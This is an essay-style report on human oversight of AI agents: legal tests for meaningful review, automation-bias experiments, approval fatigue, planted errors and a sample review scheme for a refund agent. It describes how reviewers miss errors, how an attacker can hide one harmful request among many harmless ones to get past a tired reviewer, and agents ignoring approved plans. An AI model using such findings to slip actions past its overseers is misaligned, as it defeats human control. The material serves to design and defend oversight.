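In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to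 changes in the most important parts of the site. Fortune (2026) says the reported measures included sign-off by more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes.

In its March statement, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

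If Amazon's account is right, the agent only gave advice and a person made the change after reading it, so an approval prompt for the agent's actions wouldn't have helped. As at Minab, the mistake began with an outdated record. Amazon also said its systems had allowed the engineering team's error to have "broader impact than it should have", which puts some of the responsibility on the design of those systems.

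### When human involvement counts in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

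Under guidelines that European data protection regulators wrote in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Human oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

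The GDPR doesn't govern Cigna's American claims, but they are a good illustration of how the regulators' test works.

| Question | Cigna's account | Former employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer change the result? | Yes, a denial needs the doctor's agreement | Doctors signed denials in batches |
| Was the reviewer competent? | Yes, the reviewers were doctors | They were doctors but didn't use their medical judgment |
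| Did the reviewer consider the relevant data? | Yes, the codes, the policy and other basic information | No, they didn't see patient records |
| Did the review influence results? | No figure published | No figure published |

Cigna could pass the first two parts of the test and still fail the others. A company can easily prove a reviewer's job title and power to refuse, but to prove that the reviewer considered the data, it needs a record of what the reviewer opened.

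In a Dutch case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's explanation that a specialist team reviewed such cases and that two employees had to agree. In April 2023, an appeal court found that, despite the two-person rule, Uber had not shown this involvement to be more than "purely symbolic". Among other things, Uber had said little about the reviewers' qualifications.

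### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

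The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might never learn how SCHUFA had calculated the score, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

Under this reasoning, a court deciding whether a decision is automated has to consider how far the result depended on the machine's output, as well as whether an employee was at the end of the process. In a lending agent's autonomy graph, the legally important step could be an unreviewed score several steps before the gate.

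The court didn't define "strongly". Suppose a loan officer reads every file with care and agrees with a very accurate score 98% of the time. From the results alone, that officer looks like a colleague who reads nothing and always follows the score. The officer's reasons for disagreeing in the other 2% of cases could help a company show that the officer really reviews the files.

Article 22 covers only significant decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to most of a coding agent's permission prompts or to Kiro's deletion of a computing environment. A $30 refund is probably too small to count, but closing a customer's account might be significant enough, depending on what the customer loses. Britain has since put a similar idea into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

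### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR's test is whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

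Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since in the crew experiment, training people about the bias reduced only commission errors. A company could meet the wording of this requirement with an on-screen warning and a training course, even if its reviewers then approved 300 cases an hour.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because the two-person crews in the laboratory worked together and did no better than individuals.

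These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems; Article 14 is in section 2. Data Protection Report (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards that companies can follow to comply.

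Even then, Article 14 will cover only some agents. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and an ordinary coding or refund agent isn't on its list of high-risk uses. It also doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules people wrote. A list like PxDx, which Cigna insists isn't AI, might therefore fall outside Article 14, but the GDPR would still cover it as automated processing, whether or not it is AI.

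### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green surveys 41 policies from around the world and questions their reliance on human oversight. Some of the policies forbid or limit decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

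Green cites research showing that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong recommendations, overrule right ones and often fail to tell the two apart. Green concludes that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer objections to a system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the system then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

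He would require the agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review this justification before the agency could use the system.

If reviewers catch few errors, a policy shouldn't count on them. The second argument, that the policy causes agencies to adopt worse systems, goes further and can't be tested with a survey of policy texts. Testing it would require comparing what agencies adopted with and without such a rule. Without the rule, some might have bought the same software and used it with no reviewer.

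The best reply to Green is that reviewers can do well when they have information the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software show wrong scores for some cases. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

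This was real work in a public agency, so in one respect it is stronger evidence than an experiment with students. It doesn't show that the staff caught every wrong score or that their final decisions were right. It fits Green's proposal fairly well, because the county could have used such a result as evidence that its oversight worked. By both accounts, Cigna's doctors worked mainly from the codes and policies that the software had already compared.

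Besides catching errors, human review can give people a hearing. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their side to a person, and a right to contest the decision lets them do so. Nominal review fails at this too, and it may be worse than openly having no review, because a patient who receives a letter signed by a doctor has less reason to suspect that nobody read the file.

### The moral crumple zone

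In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the person nearest to it, who had only limited control over what happened. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because their taking the blame protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

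One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, though other people had chosen the panel's design and the operators' training.

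In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named this as the immediate cause but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

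The operator bears some blame for choosing to look at the phone, and Elish's idea, which concerns how people divide blame, allows for that. But Uber decided that one person should spend hours watching a car that rarely needed help, a task the vigilance experiments suggest people do badly.

An approver who didn't choose the threshold is in a similar position. In the shop, the manager sets the $50 limit and decides how many requests each clerk must clear, and the vendor designs the approval screen. The clerk controls only whether to approve each request and how to use the minute or so before deciding, but if a bad refund goes out, the log contains the clerk's name.

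The company cases fit this pattern only partly. Amazon blamed "user error", which points to an engineer, although somebody else may have made the access role too broad. But Amazon also fixed the access rules, which suggests it didn't think one careless person was the whole problem. Cigna designed PxDx and sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. The doctors' names were on the letters, and ProPublica named some of them and published their totals, but the patients sued Cigna.

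Approvers can be responsible for what they sign. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows the denials are unread and can refuse to sign. If nobody could ever blame an approver, approval would mean even less than it does now. But refusing may hurt the doctor's standing at work when the employer counts cases every month, and the people who decided to count them share the responsibility.

A fairer approach is to hold approvers responsible for what they could have checked with the time and information they had, and to hold whoever set those conditions responsible for the rest. Under the Pentagon's software guidance, the person who approves an agent's work is accountable for it, which is reasonable only if that person can also slow the agent down. Suppose the shop's clerk has 72 seconds per request and approves a $200 refund for the wrong order. The clerk is responsible if opening the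 order record takes 20 seconds, but if it takes three minutes, the manager is responsible for setting a pace that left no time to check.

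## Trials of ways to make review work

Whoever sets the conditions for review can change the reviewers' incentives, what they see, their workload and which steps require review. Researchers have tested many such changes, but more often on students in simulators than on people approving agents' actions.

### Accountability and training

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for their performance in a flight simulator. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. A manager who holds clerks accountable for how fast they clear the review queue shouldn't expect the same benefit.

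The result may not carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect on airline pilots, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported an earlier series of experiments, with results for people who saw themselves as accountable. Those people may have been more careful to begin with.

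Telling people to check seems to have little effect. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulator, alone or in pairs, with a computer that gave six wrong recommendations.

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the computer's recommendations | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
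| They must check them, and how people come to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect, and nothing reduced omission errors. Explaining the problem takes little effort and prevented about a third of the commission errors, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. They also flew immediately after the training, so the benefit might fade over time.

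### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested screens designed to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. With one screen, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then change it. With another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and with a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

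| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | The three other screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Answered correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three new screens helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, so people probably used its good advice slightly less. Because the three had similar effects, the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a forced wait. People also found the new screens more complex than seeing the advice at once.

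*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists who read images with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first seems to make people more independent of the AI without making them much better at recognising its mistakes. That is useful if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion.

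At an approval gate for refunds, the clerk would enter what the customer is owed before seeing the agent's figure. This suits refunds because the clerk can work out the amount from the order. It is less suited to approving commands, since a programmer could hardly write out a command before seeing the one the agent proposes.

Of the remedies for such cases, a more informative prompt has the best evidence from agents. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the fullest prompt more than halved unsafe approvals compared with a short description, though the median decision took twice as long. Most of the drop came from showing more information. Stating the combined effect of the agent's steps brought a further drop, but that could be due to chance. The software behind the prompt, which tracks what data each file came from, detected 89% of 120 requests that broke the user's instructions. When it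 also blocked actions that it flagged or couldn't assess, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. Software that enforces a stated limit may therefore prevent more harm than a better prompt.

A more elaborate display can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface meant to help people find an agent's errors made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible cause was its prominent green tick marks, some of which appeared beside requirements that users had confirmed by mistake.

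### Planted errors

At many airports, software adds stored pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. If the screener reports the object, the software reveals that it was fake. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them frequent feedback and measures their performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

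Planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets the students found from 68% to 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, since feedback alone didn't explain it.

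But planted targets only helped students find targets of the same kind. When every planted target was a T, students did not find more of the Os. A clerk who gets used to planted refunds for the wrong order may not get better at noticing a forged receipt. The shop would have to keep planting new kinds of error, including some that its agent hasn't made yet.

These experiments also planted targets at a high rate. The 32 students saw one planted target for every three real images. A clerk with 20 real requests a day would need about seven planted ones to match that rate. One a day would be enough to measure the clerk's catch rate over time, but might do little to raise it.

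In an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted one error for each by changing the text of a permission prompt. The experiment shows that a company can safely plant errors in a coding agent's prompts, but it didn't test whether doing so regularly makes people more careful.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and work independently, together they catch 96%. But people who share a task may put in less effort. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than individuals either, though the second student also had multiplication problems to do.

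The evidence is mixed on whether adding a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which it didn't. It should help if the second person decides without seeing the first decision, but two people looking at the same incomplete record can still make the same mistake.

A second review is also expensive. With the costs used earlier for the refund gate, a first clerk who catches 90% of wrong refunds leaves $1 of expected loss on a $200 refund. An equally good, independent second clerk would save 90 cents of that but cost $1.50 in staff time. The second review would pay for itself only on refunds above about $330. If the second clerk caught just 30% of what the first one missed, that threshold would rise to $1,000.

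### Breaks and limits on workload

Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored people's performance at watching a clock, which supports rotating staff who monitor agents. The case for capping approvals per hour is less direct. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When software sends this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. Sending only 64% of the actions lowers that share to 42%.

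A cap could also protect against an attacker who hides one harmful request among many harmless ones. When the simulated attacker used 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never succeeded if it sent about a quarter of them.

These results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Even the three "reviewers" who disagreed about which of the 125 actions were risky were language models playing different roles. To set a cap, a company would have to measure its own reviewers, as *Flow-by-Flow* recommends.

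### Fewer gates, in better places

Companies and researchers widely recommend fewer approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and only logging low-risk steps.

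Direct evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful is weak. In Yan's study, participants who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 spent about 15% less time on them but blocked no more of the overreaching actions. Fewer prompts might still help someone who gets 200 prompts a day.

Yan's participants who wrote rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, mainly because they often chose "ask" and then approved the action. Their few "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered. A comparison cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that the way people oversaw an agent had more effect on how many problematic actions they faced than on how well they corrected them. If so, forbidding an action may be safer than relying on someone to refuse it.

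A calculation can also determine when the agent should stop for review. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) estimates how likely the agent is to get each step right, and how long a person needs to check the work, find the first mistake and have the agent redo everything after it. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that take the least time on average. If the agent is 90% accurate on each step, it has only a 35% chance of completing a ten-step task without a mistake, so waiting until the end to check often means a long search for the mistake.

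In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%) compared with one check at the end. They cut it by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints. But every task in the main comparison contained a mistake, so with a very reliable agent, the checkpoints would often just add time. The model also accounts only for time and assumes the agent can redo a wrong step, so an irreversible step needs its own gate, however accurate the agent is.

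### Approving a whole plan

A person can review the agent's whole plan before it starts, when changing course is easy. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, but plan review can also become a formality. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing straight through. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

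Waypoint is a tool that marks the assumptions and decisions in a coding agent's plan and lets the developer comment on each one. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers use it for one task and an ordinary plan mode for another.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' requests in the plan that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
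| Average time for the agent to do the work | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of the agent's work | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The requests differed between the two tools, so those made with Waypoint may have been easier to carry out. All 32 pieces of software passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, even though one lacked the planned web and mobile versions. Developers were more willing to let the agent run alone after using Waypoint, but they scored no better on a quiz about the planned change. Part of what they gained may therefore have been confidence rather than a better understanding of the change.

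Letting people edit an agent's plan but not review its steps may even lead to fewer tasks being done correctly. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent completed 54% of tasks correctly with no human involvement, 47% when people could edit only the plan, and 56% when they could edit the plan and also reviewed each step. These differences could be due to chance, but they give little reason to think that reviewing a plan makes later checks unnecessary. The table's result of 11 of 18 also shows that an agent doesn't always follow a plan that a person approved.

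### Rules for changing the rules

Several remedies are meant to address settings that loosen over time. Support for them comes from recommendations and from usage records showing that permissions accumulate, rather than from trials comparing companies with and without the remedies.

AWS advises that riskier types of operation should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. Someone then has to decide again whether the permission still makes sense. They could renew it without thinking, so the renewal request should show how often the agent has used the permission and what went wrong.

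Someone can also check a random sample of the steps that run without review. The sample must be random because customers complain only about errors they notice and dislike. A customer who receives $80 instead of $8, for example, may not complain.

Finally, a second person can sign any change to a threshold. That person should not benefit from faster work, or both signers may be responding to the same pressure. If the online shop's manager raises the refund limit to $75 for Christmas, someone in finance could approve the change with an end date of 7 January. The limit would then return to $50 unless someone made a new decision.

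### A review scheme for the refund agent

The numbers below are illustrative, and the scheme as a whole is untested. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 refunds a day, 180 of them for $50 or less, and a careful check of each refund takes three minutes.

| What the shop does | Staff time per day | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the 180 small refunds for a day, then pays them automatically | None | Recommended only |
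| Has a clerk approve the 20 larger ones, with the ticket, the order and earlier refunds on one screen | 60 minutes | Experiments on agents' requests |
| Hides the agent's figure on five of those 20 until the clerk enters one | 5 minutes extra | Experiments on AI advice |
| Plants one bad request, which the software will never pay | 3 minutes | Airport practice and search experiments |
| Has a second clerk decide separately on refunds above $1,000, about two a week | 1 minute | Mixed experiments |
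| Has a supervisor recheck 11 random refunds, two of them approved by the clerk | 33 minutes | Recommended only |

Review takes 102 minutes a day, while checking all 200 refunds would take ten hours. No clerk gets more than ten requests an hour, and extra requests wait or go to a colleague. Closing an account still needs approval, and changing where refunds go is still forbidden. Any new permission to skip review expires after 90 days. A change to the $50 limit needs a reason, an end date and a signature from finance.

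The clerks should know that some requests are planted. If the shop punishes every miss, clerks may protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, so the shop also has to count the good refunds they reject. The results are more useful for adjusting the workload and the screen than for ranking employees.

### Measurements that reveal nominal review

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that a person's activity, their confidence, and a correct final result are not enough to show real oversight. The shop therefore needs several measurements, starting with the share of planted errors the clerk catches. A clerk who normally catches 80% would miss all five planted errors in a week only about once in 3,000 weeks, so the test quickly exposes a clerk who approves everything. Smaller changes in the catch rate take much longer to detect. If the clerk catches 40 of 50 planted errors over ten weeks,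 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

The software should also record how long each decision takes and whether the clerk opened the order. If opening and reading it takes at least 20 seconds, a five-second approval can't have included a proper check.

The rejection rate is more informative when the shop combines it with the supervisor's rechecks. Suppose the clerk correctly rejects ten of 1,000 requests. The supervisor rechecks 100 of the approved ones and finds four wrong, which suggests about 40 errors among all the approvals. The clerk would then be catching roughly ten of 50 errors, or 20%, although someone who saw only the 1% rejection rate might have thought the agent was very good.

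| What the records show | Likely explanation | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk misses most planted errors and decides in seconds | Nominal review | The clerk's workload and targets |
| The clerk misses most planted errors but takes minutes | The clerk checks the wrong thing or lacks evidence | The screen or the training |
| The clerk catches planted errors, but rechecks find many bad approvals | The planted errors are too easy or too unlike the real ones | The planted requests |
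| The clerk catches planted errors and rarely rejects anything, and rechecks find nothing | The agent is good | Perhaps the $50 limit |

A log of setting changes should record the old and new values, the reason, the end date and both signatures. The shop should also track what share of its refund money goes out without review. If that share rises from 20% to 35% while the limit stays at $50, customers may have learned to split their claims, or a software update may have added another way to pay refunds.

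### Does this bring back the delay?

Companies buy agents to get work done faster, and checking the agents' work takes away some of that speed. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent's reasoning too closely turns "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". Automation can be worthwhile even when people supervise it badly. In Skitka's simulator, students with the imperfect computer responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, even though they missed far more of the events the computer failed to flag.

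The refund scheme keeps most of the saving in labour, because staff spend about a sixth of the time they would need to check everything. It slows some refunds, since customers with large claims wait for a clerk and those with small ones wait a day, which may matter little if the bank takes several days anyway. In the checkpoint experiment, well-timed review saved time because people caught early mistakes before the agent built on them. Waypoint was less encouraging because it added about ten minutes of planning and nearly seven minutes of agent time per task.

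None of these trials measured how much harm review prevented in a working company for each hour of delay. The objection is strongest when the work has to move faster than any competent reviewer, as with a missile attack, because more checking can't help there.

However, even a nominal gate causes delay, because the customer with a $200 claim waits for the clerk whether or not the clerk opens the order. If the clerk still misses planted errors with a better screen and a lighter workload, the shop would do better to remove the gate and spend the 60 minutes on rechecks, or to stop the agent from issuing large refunds.
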